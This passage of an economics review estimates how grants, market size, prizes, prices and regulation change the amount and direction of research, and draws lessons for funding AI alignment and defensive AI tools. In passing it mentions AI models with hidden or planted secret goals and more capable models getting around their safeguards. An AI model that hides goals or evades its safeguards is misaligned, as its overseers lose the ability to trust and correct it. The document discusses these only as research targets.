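| Highly original patent | −1.4 | +7.0 | 8.4 (2.8) | 3.6% |
| More than one later SBIR award | +9.3 | −0.7 | −10.0 (5.3) | 3.1% |

Winning a specific award mostly helped a firm win more SBIR awards. Winning an open award helped it sell to the military, raise money and obtain patents, even though open awards were only about $50,000, a third the size of specific ones. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95 percent range for the difference in patenting is about 4 to 31 points. Using all 21,365 applications since 2003 gives more precise estimates, with differences of about 9 to 11 points in the first three rows.

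Among 507 firms that had first applied to a specific competition and later to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 16 percentage points and of a patent by 11, although the patent result is only marginally significant. This suggests that the open competitions did not succeed only because they attracted different firms, with more applicants from places like Silicon Valley and more that already had venture capital. Some specific competitions drew more diverse applications, which suggests their topics were broader. Winning one of these raised the chance of a patent by 7 percentage points more than winning one with a narrow topic.

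The defence-contract measure is indirect because it records whether the firm won a later contract, which need not involve the technology that the award paid for. The best-known winner, the military technology company Anduril, won an open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril already had venture capital, and nobody can say how much one small award contributed to its success.

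None of these results can be converted into an elasticity. That would require a percentage change in funding, which is undefined for a firm that goes from no grant to a $50,000 grant. The results also measure individual firms' chances of each outcome. If an investor backs a grant winner instead of another company, the winner's chance of funding rises, but the total amount of research may stay the same.

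The cost per extra success is easier to calculate. An open award of $50,000 that raises a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 11.8 percentage points costs $50,000 / 0.118, or about $420,000, for each additional firm that gets it. The same calculation for an energy grant gives $150,000 / 0.09, or about $1.7 million. Open awards cost about $560,000 for each additional firm with a patent.

Howell and colleagues suspect that Phase 1 is effective partly because of the prospect of a Phase 2 award. If so, the costs above are too low. Air Force Phase 2 awards average about $830,000. If a third of Phase 1 winners received one (an invented share), the expected public cost per winner would rise from $50,000 to about $327,000, and the cost of each additional venture-backed firm would rise from $420,000 to $2.8 million.

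The cost estimates may also be too high, because they leave out benefits to other firms. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology), in its account of National Academies reviews, reports evidence that Department of Energy awards stimulate complementary innovation by firms working on related technologies.

### A range for direct funding

The results that can go into one unit are these:

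| Field and measure | Elasticity | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: private patents, from funding windfalls | 0.44 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Medicine: private patents, from all changes in funding | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| Defence: companies' own research spending | 0.5 to 0.6 (0.43 in the first draft) | Not converted |
| Defence: total research spending, if government pays 20 to 50 percent | 0.60 to 0.80 | Not converted |

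A reasonable range for the elasticity for direct funding is 0.2 to 0.7, with 0.45 as a middle value. This range covers about one standard error on either side of the medical windfall estimate, the only one here that both measures research output and relies on something close to a lottery. The usual two standard errors would give a range of 0 to 0.9, which is too wide to plan with. The less strict medical estimates fall well inside the narrower range.

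The defence estimate provides less support than the similar numbers suggest, because it measures spending rather than research, and only the companies' share of that spending. Total defence spending responds more strongly, but part of the increase goes into higher pay for researchers. The response of research itself should therefore be lower than 0.6 to 0.8, though how much lower is a guess. This leaves the range heavily dependent on a single study in one field.

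At an elasticity of 0.45, doubling a field's funding eventually produces 37 percent more research. The increase is 15 percent at an elasticity of 0.2 and 62 percent at 0.7. These increases are on top of baseline growth.

How the money is spent could matter as much as where the true average lies within that range. Two of the programmes above, the specific Air Force awards and the second stage of the energy grants, had almost no useful effect at the margin. A funder who copied either might gain almost nothing, even if the average elasticity is high.

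Grants seem to help firms more when the work is at an early stage. Early grants helped energy firms get a new technology under way, while larger, later grants did little. This is probably because a young firm with an untested idea has few other sources of money, whereas a firm whose idea has worked can often turn to investors. Basic research doesn't always respond more to funding than applied research does, however, since basic and applied NIH grants led to patents about equally often.

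Evidence from the energy grants fits this explanation. The grants had stronger effects on firms that were short of finance, young firms and firms without earlier patents. The effects were also larger for hardware than for software, so similar grants for AI tools may achieve less, since software usually needs less money to get started. Firm size by itself is a poor guide. In the Air Force study, the advantage of open awards for winning defence contracts appeared only among firms with more than about five employees, while the advantage for raising venture capital was concentrated among firms less than about four years old. These subgroup estimates have large margins of error.

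Funding newcomers may matter more than funding small firms in general. In 2019, about half of the Department of Energy's award winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Department of Defense. The energy programme also sets broader topics, such as solar hardware and software in general. Howell and colleagues suggest that both differences help explain why energy grants worked and Air Force awards on specific topics did not.

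Acemoglu places the Air Force results beside evidence that top-down incentives for Chinese academics distorted the direction of their research, which adds to the case for open calls. But an equally open call for AI safety might not redirect much research. The Air Force invited firms to adapt technology they were already developing for civilian customers, and it measured success partly by venture capital and patents. A similar call could attract a lot of safety work that developers would find commercially useful anyway, and very little on problems that no customer will pay to solve. A reasonable compromise would be to specify the problem, such as detecting hidden goals in a model, and leave the method to the applicants. No study here tested exactly that, though the broader topics within the Air Force's specific competitions come close.

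## How much do larger markets and prizes raise research?

Unlike grants, pull incentives such as larger markets and prizes pay only for results, so the funder doesn't have to pick the right team and keeps the money if every team fails. Researchers must cover their own costs until they succeed, so they will try only if the reward is large enough to justify those costs and the risk that they fail or a rival succeeds first.

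Most estimates come from medicine. When the market for a type of drug grows by 10 percent, research on it seems to rise by 2 to 6 percent. One well-known study found that the same growth led to nearly 40 percent more new drugs, but much of the gap between this and the other estimates comes from how the study measured the market. The evidence on prizes is more limited, and the best-known promise to buy vaccines probably did more to increase their supply than to encourage their invention.

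### Drugs for an ageing population

Sales and invention can rise together for two reasons. A large market attracts research, and a good new drug creates a larger market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom to separate the two. They worked out how much people of each age spent on 33 categories of drugs in the late 1990s and held those habits fixed. Only the total income of each age group, which depends partly on its size, could then change the market between 1970 and 2000:

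potential market for a category = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × total income of the group)

As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. Drug companies had no influence over this, so if new drugs followed the same pattern, the change in market size was probably the cause.

As the baby boomers aged, the US regulator approved more new drugs in the categories whose potential markets grew. Each 1 percent of extra growth in a category's potential market went with about 3.8 percent more new non-generic drugs (95 percent range 1.6 to 6.1). For drugs with a new active ingredient, the increase was 3.5 percent. Allowing for public research grants made almost no difference. But excluding antibiotics lowers the 3.8 percent estimate to 1.7 percent, with a margin of error that includes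 zero.

An elasticity near 4 is hard to believe if it means that a market with 10 percent more sales attracts nearly 40 percent more drugs. Acemoglu and Linn point out that the potential market leaves out changes in how much medicine each person uses. In a survey of American doctors between 1980 and 2000, actual drug use rose by 4.06 percent for every 1 percent rise in the potential market. Dividing one figure by the other gives

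elasticity to the actual market = 3.82 / 4.06 ≈ 0.94

so new drugs rise almost in proportion to the market. The 4.06 is itself a rough estimate, with a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 7.2. Even if the 3.82 were exact, the converted elasticity could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 4. Patients may also have used more medicine because better drugs had appeared, in which case the conversion makes the elasticity look too low.

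The estimate is better evidence of which drugs companies develop than of how many they develop in total, because it compares drug categories within the same period. When Acemoglu and Linn did not control for changes common to all categories, the elasticity fell from 3.8 to 0.22 for new drugs and from 3.5 to 0.41 for new active ingredients. Many other things changed over those decades, so the lower figures don't cleanly measure the total response. But they suggest that a larger market for AI safety would shift what AI researchers work on more than it would expand AI research as a whole. Because alignment is a small part of the field, that shift would increase alignment research by a much larger percentage than it would reduce other AI research.

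Companies also seem to plan far ahead. The number of drugs approved with new ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market five years after approval, and approval usually comes 10 to 15 years after the research. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies react to demand they expect in 10 to 20 years. Companies can plan for ageing more easily than for a government's future interest in AI safety, because ageing is easier to forecast.

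### A much lower estimate from worldwide sales

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, measured market size by drug revenue, using sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007. They counted only drugs with new active ingredients. Because eleven years don't cover a drug's whole commercial life, they estimated sales in the missing years from the usual pattern for drugs of its type. They then used population, deaths from each disease and national income to isolate changes in revenue that new drugs had not caused.

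The preferred estimate is that 10 percent more expected revenue leads to 2.3 percent more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. This is an average across types of drug, each with its own elasticity. A single elasticity for all types was only 0.10, and estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 across methods.

There are good reasons to expect an elasticity below one. Dubois and colleagues illustrate one of them with a standard model of competition between similar products. Suppose N drugs compete for m patients. Each drug gets m/N of the patients, and competition also lowers the profit per patient in proportion to 1/N. Profit per drug is then proportional to m/N². Companies keep entering until this profit only just covers the fixed cost of developing a drug, K, so

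N is proportional to √(m/K)

Twice as many patients therefore bring 1.41 times as many drugs, an elasticity of 0.5. The number of drugs rises even more slowly if companies in a bigger market spend more on improving each one. The easiest discoveries may also run out, which would slow the rise further.

Measuring actual rather than potential markets lowers Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity from 3.8 to 0.94, which accounts for a factor of about four in the difference between the two studies. Another factor of four separates 0.94 from Dubois and colleagues' 0.23. Stricter counting of new drugs explains little of this remaining gap, because Acemoglu and Linn found almost the same elasticity for new active ingredients as for all new drugs. The choice of countries may explain more. Dubois and colleagues suggest that higher American profit margins could raise estimates based on the United States alone,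 and when Acemoglu and Linn added the populations of western Europe and Japan, their elasticity fell from 5.4 to 3.3 on a comparable measure. Dubois and colleagues also studied a later period, which may matter if new drugs had become harder to find.

The two studies' estimates look closer in dollars. Dubois and colleagues estimate that it takes about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue to bring about one more drug, which is the discounted value of $203 million a year for 20 years. Acemoglu and Linn's rough figure is $1.5 billion over 15 years, but they treated growth in the potential market as growth in sales. Their own conversion factor of four raises it to about $6 billion. These sums use different years' prices and only one discounts future sales, so $2.5 billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

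### Vaccines and the stages of research

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three US policies that suddenly changed the demand for vaccines or their manufacturers' legal risk. A 1986 law created a fund to compensate people harmed by certain childhood vaccines, which protected manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 health authorities recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination. All three policies aimed to increase the use of existing vaccines, but they also made it more profitable to develop better ones.

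Finkelstein compared the diseases these policies affected with up to 26 others between 1983 and 1999. Before 1987, each affected disease averaged about 0.5 clinical trials a year, and the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year. She describes this as a 2.5-fold increase. Trials began to rise about a year after each policy, and extra approvals followed after seven years or more.

The amount of research per dollar was small. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected yearly revenue by $518 million and $98 million, an average of $308 million. Each trial represented $16.2 million of expected research spending, so

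extra research per extra dollar of revenue = 1.2 × $16.2 million / $308 million ≈ $0.06

A buyer who wanted only the research would have had to spend about $16 for each $1 of it. That can still be a good deal for a health ministry, which also gets vaccines, but it would be a poor one for a foundation that has no use for them. Finkelstein also estimates that for most of the affected diseases the new research mainly helped companies take customers from each other, although in one case its benefits exceeded those of the extra vaccinations.

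She found no clear increase in animal trials or patents. This is weak evidence that early research didn't respond, because her data on animal trials were poor and the margin of error leaves room for a near doubling. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, provide stronger evidence. Medicare began to subsidise prescription drugs in 2006, which enlarged the market for medicines that older people use, but they found no effect on biomedical research in the following decade. Blume-Kohout and Sood studied the same change and found that clinical trials rose by 2.8 percent for each 1 percent of market growth. Demand seems to increase mainly work that is already close to a product. A bigger market for safe AI would then encourage companies to improve tests and safeguards they already know how to build, and might do little for basic questions such as how goals form inside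 a model.

### The likely elasticity

Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation*, compared 75 diseases, measuring each market by deaths weighted by national income. A disease with a 10 percent larger market had 4.3 percent more clinical trials, an elasticity of 0.43. The elasticity was 0.61 among cancers and 0.47 among infectious diseases. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of market size from other differences between diseases, such as how hard they are to treat. Most of the earlier studies they review also give elasticities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

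| Study | Measure of the market | Measure of research | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential US market | New drugs | 3.8 |
| Acemoglu and Linn, converted | Actual US drug use | New drugs | About 0.9 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Revenue in 14 countries | New active ingredients | 0.23 |
| Agarwal and Gaule | Deaths weighted by income | Clinical trials | 0.43 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug coverage | Clinical trials | 2.8 |

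A reasonable planning range for the elasticity is 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.4 in the middle. Doubling the market would then raise research by 15 to 52 percent, with a middle value of 32 percent. The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end. Studies that follow the same diseases as their markets change are the better test of cause, and several of them found elasticities near or above one. The Medicare estimate may be too high because the programme also gave drug companies more cash to spend, and because many trials fail.

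These percentages only make sense for a market that already exists. Companies buy security software, so a funder can estimate the effect of a 10 percent increase in sales. Alignment research has hardly any sales, so a promise to buy its results would create a market from almost nothing. For alignment, an estimate of research per dollar, like Finkelstein's six cents, is a safer starting point than an elasticity.

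### Why COVID-19 research outran its market

In 2020 researchers responded to COVID-19 far more strongly than they usually do to a market of its size. Agarwal and Gaule estimated how many people an uncontrolled epidemic might kill and applied the usual relationship between market size and the number of trials. With an elasticity of 0.43 and about 30 million deaths, they predicted 150 trials, but researchers started 1,433. Under other assumptions about deaths and the elasticity, the actual number was 4 to 26 times the prediction.

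Most of this was additional research. The total number of new trials rose 38 percent in 2020. Trials for other diseases fell about 10 percent in the middle of the year but recovered by the end, and were down less than 2 percent over the whole year, according to Agarwal in *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation*. The supply of people able to run trials was evidently more flexible than many economists would have guessed, at least for a year.

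Universities, hospitals and other public institutions ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials, which makes profit an unlikely explanation for most of them. Scientists wanted to help and stood to make their reputations if they succeeded. Governments also paid for early work, which may be why American and Chinese vaccine candidates moved about two months faster than others. The disease was new, so nobody had used up the easy ideas, and the Economics Observatory adds that new treatments had no older drugs to compete with. The prediction also left out the cost of lockdowns, which gave governments and scientists a reason to act besides preventing deaths.

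The number of trials may overstate how much Covid research achieved, since Agarwal and Gaule didn't measure the trials' quality and many tested existing drugs. But the vaccines worked, and arrived years sooner than most experts had expected. If a serious AI accident convinced researchers and governments that they faced an emergency, alignment research could also grow much faster than an elasticity of 0.4 implies. Funders can't plan on such an emergency, and neither a prize nor a larger market would have the same effect.

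### Prizes for farm machinery

The longest record of prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matched all 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards with British patents. The Society announced most prizes a year in advance and offered money and medals.

Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine brought 7 percent more entries, an elasticity of about 0.1. Each extra medal brought 12 percent more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their value. Doubling the money added little to the total reward, because it covered on average only about a third of the price of one machine, and inventors earned far more by telling farmers that they had won.

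Prize entries don't prove that anyone invented more, and the Society may have chosen subjects where invention was already speeding up. But between 1856 and 1872 it rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, which is unlikely to have matched existing trends in invention. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8 percent more patents, and with 18 percent more of the patents that inventors later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1 percent. The estimates for medals are weaker after controlling for prize money, and there was no clear effect on patents over the full century.

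Inventors don't appear to have stopped working on other machines to compete for the prizes. Of the 454 people who entered more than once during the rotation, 95 changed category, and a prize did not make switching measurably more likely. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the prizes what farmers needed. Some of the increase may still reflect timing, since inventors who knew the schedule could hold back a finished machine until its category came up for a prize.

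Prizes at the Royal Society of Arts seem to have done less. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its awards between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both. An AI company is more likely to enter a contest if it keeps the right to sell its entry, though a funder who wants every developer to adopt a safety method may prefer to make the method public.

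### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Around 2010, donors promised $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. This was the first trial of an advance market commitment. Donors paid extra for the first doses, and in return companies agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at lower prices (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*).

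The binding promise solves what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a large buyer can push the price down until it barely covers the cost of production. A company that expects this won't invest. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022), the donor avoids the problem by fixing the terms before the company invests, and the best terms depend heavily on how far the product is from completion.

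Companies have since developed three vaccines under the commitment, and health workers have immunised more than 150 million children. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) estimates that the vaccines saved about 700,000 lives. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews, recommends further checks on the paper's estimates.

These totals are weak evidence that the commitment led to invention. American children had been receiving a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, so the basic science was already done. The money also looks too small to have caused three new products. Dubois and colleagues estimate that it takes $2.5 billion in extra revenue to bring about one new drug, so $1.5 billion would on average bring about 0.6 of one, although vaccines may differ. More plausibly, the commitment led companies to build capacity and supply poor countries sooner and more cheaply. The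 number of immunised children overstates even that effect, because donors would have bought some vaccine anyway.

The same distinction matters for AI. A promise to buy tools that repair hospital software could spread existing methods to hospitals that can't afford them, which may be worth the money even if it leads to no new research. Promising to buy a reliable test for hidden goals in a model would instead mean paying for an invention that may not be possible yet.

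### What a pull incentive needs

A pull incentive needs a target that judges can test, a funder that researchers trust to pay, and competitors who can afford to try. Defensive AI tools come reasonably close to meeting all three conditions, but alignment research has trouble with each, especially setting a testable target.

The agricultural society's judges tested machines carefully. They ran reapers on working farms, measured the force needed to pull a plough, and kept the public away until they had finished. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, then awarded it a year later to an improved machine. The trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, and this expense was a major reason the society later held fewer competitions.

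Organisers can test tools that repair software in a similar way, by planting flaws in real programs and checking whether each repair stops an attack without breaking anything. The American government's AI Cyber Challenge judged its entrants roughly this way. Early detection of disease outbreaks is harder to test, because real outbreaks are rare and judges would have to rely mostly on old data or simulations.

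In alignment, judges can measure how long a model's safeguards withstand skilled attackers. They can also train a model to have a secret goal and ask teams to find it. But a method that finds planted goals may miss goals that arise by accident, and judges can't score teams on those because nobody knows the right answers. A large prize would encourage teams to become good at finding planted goals. Grants are better suited to work whose main value is a better understanding of the problem, because it would be hard to write a contract for that work.

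Developers need to trust that the payer will keep its promise after they succeed. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, and after a long dispute he received part of the money in 1773. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that very large markets carry a similar risk, because the more people need a drug, the harder it is politically for a company to charge a high price. A company with the only good defence against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could expect the same pressure to keep its price down.

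Foundations and governments can reduce this risk with a binding contract, independent judges and money set aside in advance. Cash would be safer than shares in AI companies, which could lose their value before anyone wins. The payer for a defensive tool can also be its user, as when a health ministry buys software for its own hospitals. This is rarely true of alignment research. A foundation can reward a better safety method, but only AI developers can apply it to their models, so the foundation may pay in full for a method that nobody uses. Making part of the payment depend on adoption would help, if developers let someone verify that they use the method.

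Competitors also need money before they win. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight. That looks like good value for the funder, but only teams with wealthy backers or other reasons to build a spacecraft could take part. Many security firms and university groups can work on open-source software with modest budgets, but far fewer can study the most advanced AI models in depth, because the developers control access and the computing is expensive. Those developers would be the most likely winners of a big alignment prize, perhaps for work they had already planned.

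Small grants and guaranteed access to models would let more teams enter. Medals could also help, since alignment researchers care about their reputations. But the agricultural medals were valuable largely because farmers bought the winning machines, so an alignment award would have a similar effect only if customers, insurers or regulators preferred AI systems that used the winning method.

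## How much do prices and regulation change what is researched?

On the available estimates, prices and rules affect research less than grants or larger markets do. When energy prices rise by 10 percent, energy technologies' share of patents grows by about 0.6 percent in the first year and eventually by 3.5 percent. When the cost of complying with pollution rules rises by 10 percent, research spending rises by about 1.5 percent. A ban with a deadline may have a much larger effect, but that effect is hard to express as an elasticity. These findings are hard to apply to AI, because AI developers pay no close equivalent of a fuel price.

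### Energy prices

Popp used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how research responded to energy prices. He dated each patent by its application, which is close to when the research took place, and calculated each energy technology's share of all successful domestic applications. A general rise in patenting leaves these shares unchanged, so his estimate measures how much research shifted toward energy technologies.

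The long-run elasticity across 11 technologies is 0.354, according to Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*. In his model, companies predict future energy prices from past ones, and each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the price one year later. A lasting price rise therefore takes time to change what they expect:

elasticity by year n = 0.354 × (1 − 0.829^n)

This gives a response of 0.06 in the first year, 0.11 in the second, 0.22 in the fifth and 0.30 in the tenth. The response builds at close to the pace Bloom and colleagues found for tax credits, but in the long run it is a third as large. One likely reason is that a tax credit makes research cheaper, while a higher energy price only makes some of its results more valuable.

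American solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. An elasticity of 0.354 can't account for that increase, since even a doubling of energy prices would imply a rise of only 28 percent. The oil crisis also alarmed governments and the public, which probably drew in many inventors, much as the pandemic did in medicine.

Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patents in most of the technologies had already peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes this to inventors having used up the better ideas, and he found that new energy patents became less likely to be cited over time. Weaker political support is a less convincing explanation, because the decline began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest. When Popp replaced his measure of existing knowledge with a time trend, the elasticity was negative.

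Prices work better when buyers can see what they are paying for. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1998) linked a quarter to a half of the efficiency gains in new air conditioners and water heaters, the products Acemoglu discusses, to rising energy prices. The models on sale became much more responsive to energy prices after the government required product labels. Minimum standards also raised average efficiency, though a sizeable part of the improvement seems unrelated to prices or rules. In AI, publishing results from a common safety test might have a similar effect to labels, because customers have no reason to pay more for a safer AI model if they can't tell which one is safer.

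### Clean and dirty cars

Higher fuel prices have increased research on clean cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and reduced research on dirty ones (internal combustion engines). *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used patents from 80 countries and found that companies that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. It estimated the price each company faced by averaging fuel prices across countries, taxes included, with more weight on countries where the company had filed more patents.

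When two kinds of research move in opposite directions, the balance between them shifts by more than either one does:

elasticity of the clean-to-dirty ratio = elasticity of clean patents − elasticity of dirty patents

Suppose, with invented figures, that the elasticity with respect to fuel prices is 0.4 for clean patents and −0.3 for dirty ones. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices then raises clean patents by 4 percent, cuts dirty ones by 3 percent and raises the ratio of clean to dirty patents by about 7 percent. A grant with an elasticity of 0.4 for clean patents usually wouldn't affect dirty research. A price that raised alignment research and cut capability research would therefore narrow the gap between them more than such a grant would.

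Past research mattered as well as price. Companies that had done a lot of clean research, or were surrounded by it, went on to do more, while a large stock of dirty knowledge led to more dirty patents and fewer clean ones. In a simulation that Dugoua and Moscona describe, fuel prices would have had to rise by 20 percent for clean knowledge to overtake dirty knowledge by the 2020s. It is less clear whether that lead would have lasted without further help, because Acemoglu's re-use of the same car data points to a stable mix of clean and dirty.

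Without pressure from prices or regulation, engineers may use technical progress for other goals. Dugoua and Moscona cite work by Knittel on American cars from 1980 to the early 2000s, when manufacturers favoured power and size. If manufacturers had held both at 1980 levels, fuel economy could have improved by 60 percent. Similarly, AI developers can use a better training method to make a model more capable or more reliable, and customers may pay mainly for capability.

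A price change may also do little to move people between fields. In separate work, Dugoua and Gerarden found that after natural gas prices jumped, most of the extra clean energy research came from inventors who already worked on clean energy. If AI is similar, making unsafe systems more expensive would first increase demand for existing alignment researchers, and only later persuade capability researchers to switch.

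### Compliance costs and the design of rules

Jaffe and Palmer (1997) compared how much American industries spent on controlling pollution with how much research they did. Popp reports that they found an elasticity of 0.15, meaning that 1% more pollution-control spending was associated with 0.15% more research spending, and no relationship with patents. The true response to stricter rules could be higher, because pollution-control spending is a flawed measure of strictness. A company that invents a cheaper way to comply will spend less on compliance, which makes the rule look weaker than it is.

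The design of a rule affects which problems researchers work on. Before 1990, most new coal power plants in the United States had to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their emissions. Engineers made scrubbers cheaper to run, but had no reason to make them remove more. The 1990 Clean Air Act required larger cuts, let power companies choose how to achieve them, and introduced tradable permits.

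Popp found that scrubber patents became less common after the 1990 Clean Air Act, since some companies switched to low-sulphur coal or bought permits instead. But the new inventions removed more pollution, so patent counts alone would be a misleading way to compare the Act with the old rule. Knowledge from each year's patents raised removal efficiency by 1.71 percent, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide.

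A pass-or-fail safety test for AI would resemble the old scrubber rule. Developers would look for cheaper ways to pass and have little reason to do better than the pass mark. Dugoua and Moscona add that companies may even hide an improvement if they expect the regulator to respond with a tougher standard. Companies can also exploit the details of a rule. American fuel economy standards depend on a vehicle's footprint, which encouraged manufacturers to make larger vehicles. An AI rule that applied only above a certain model size could encourage developers to build models just below that size.

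Europe's carbon market puts a price on emissions through tradable permits. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that companies in the market filed more low-carbon patents, with no sign that they did less research on other things. In the car industry, by contrast, dirty research fell. Calel later concluded that such markets mainly encourage companies to adopt existing technology. Like the vaccine commitment, a similar measure for AI might spread existing defensive tools but do little for unsolved alignment problems.

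### Bans with a deadline

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) found that the treaty increased both scientific research and invention related to CFC substitutes. Dugoua called the increase substantial in an earlier version of the study. To separate the treaty's effect from general progress in chemistry, Dugoua compared possible CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

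A ban can have a large effect where a modest tax has almost none. Suppose a substitute chemical adds $10 to the cost of a refrigerator. With a $3 tax, the old chemical is still $7 cheaper, so nobody buys the substitute, and a chemist who cuts its extra cost to $8 gains no sales. If the government bans the old chemical from a certain date, the substitute gets the entire market, and a company that can make it for $8 extra can undercut one that needs $10.

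In Popp's model, companies take years to become convinced that a higher energy price will last. With a believable regulatory deadline, they know in advance when the market will change, which is useful if they have to build a laboratory or factory first. They have much less reason to invest if they expect the government to postpone the deadline. Progress on substitutes then makes it easier for governments to tighten the rules, as happened with the ozone treaty.

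An elasticity is of little use here, as with a promise to buy alignment research, because the market for a substitute may start close to zero. The price of the old product also becomes effectively infinite.

The ozone treaty also had the advantage that inspectors can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. A regulator enforcing a ban on models with hidden goals would need a test that alignment researchers are still trying to invent. A deadline looks more practical for defensive AI. A government could require hospital software to withstand a published set of automated attacks within three years, and security companies would know what to build and when hospitals would need it.

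### What could act as a price in AI

Governments cannot tax AI risk by the unit, as they can carbon, because nobody can measure it that way. They could instead fine developers who break a rule, make them liable for harm, require audits, or make computing power more expensive. Fines and liability come closest to a price on harm. Audits add a cost before release, and more expensive computing power raises the cost of developing any AI system, whether or not it is dangerous.

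In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) makes a theoretical case for liability. In his model, scientists choose between two versions of a new technology, either of which might prove harmful. If one version is ahead and scientists split evenly, those working on the leading version can expect more than twice the return of those working on the other, so more scientists join them. Liability generally works better than banning a version in advance, because developers have to take possible harm into account but can keep a version whose benefits outweigh it.

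Gans also questions the usual argument for spreading research across alternatives. Extra work on the leading version can serve as insurance if it makes that version useful enough to be worth keeping even after some harm is discovered.

These results depend on assumptions that don't fit a catastrophe. In the model, people learn about harm by using the technology and can then switch to the alternative at no cost. A disaster may leave no chance to switch. A court also can't collect more in damages than a company owns, so the developer would lose less than everyone else in the worst outcomes. Liability would probably do more about everyday failures, such as an AI tool damaging a hospital's records, than about the risks that motivate much alignment research.

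### More expensive computing power

A higher price for computing power would slow capability research, but it would also make safety work more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete to win a race and divide their computing between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

safety = A × (safety computing)^α × performance^(−θ)

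Here α and β describe how well extra computing improves safety and performance, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance grows. A and B are constants. Putting performance into the safety equation gives

safety is proportional to (safety computing)^α × (performance computing)^(−θβ)

A 1 percent increase in safety computing raises safety by α percent, and a 1 percent increase in performance computing lowers it by θβ percent. When the price of computing rises, developers buy less for both purposes. If the developers are identical and all pay the same price, a higher price raises safety only if θβ is larger than α, meaning that performance computing harms safety more than safety computing helps it. The paper's introduction states this condition the other way round, but its equations give the version here.

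The effect of a price rise on safety can easily change sign, depending on θ. Safety in the model means the odds against a developer causing a disaster. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise leads developers to cut both uses of computing by 20 percent. Those odds improve by about 6 percent if θ is 1.5 and worsen by about 5 percent if θ is 0.5. Nobody has a good measurement of θ for advanced AI. It may be low for products such as self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe, and high if more capable models are better at getting around their safeguards.

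Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising computing for a single developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend on safety. This result assumes that developers care about winning but gain nothing from finishing sooner. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race, and can reduce safety even when it goes to a developer somewhat more careful than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues tested all these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically.

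Alignment researchers outside the large companies would also have to pay the higher price. A government could compensate them with free computing, which would combine a price on capability research with a grant for alignment research. The model doesn't cover this combination, but combining the two would avoid the main problem with charging everyone the same price.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

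In an economic model by Tsoy (2026), fines, subsidies and sufficiently strict audits all increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* considers a company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. The firms lose money when their products make harmful mistakes, and both they and the provider can pay for further safety training.

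When the firms do some of this training themselves, the total amount of safety work follows a simple rule:

safety work is proportional to (cost of failures / cost of safety work)^(1/(1 + g))

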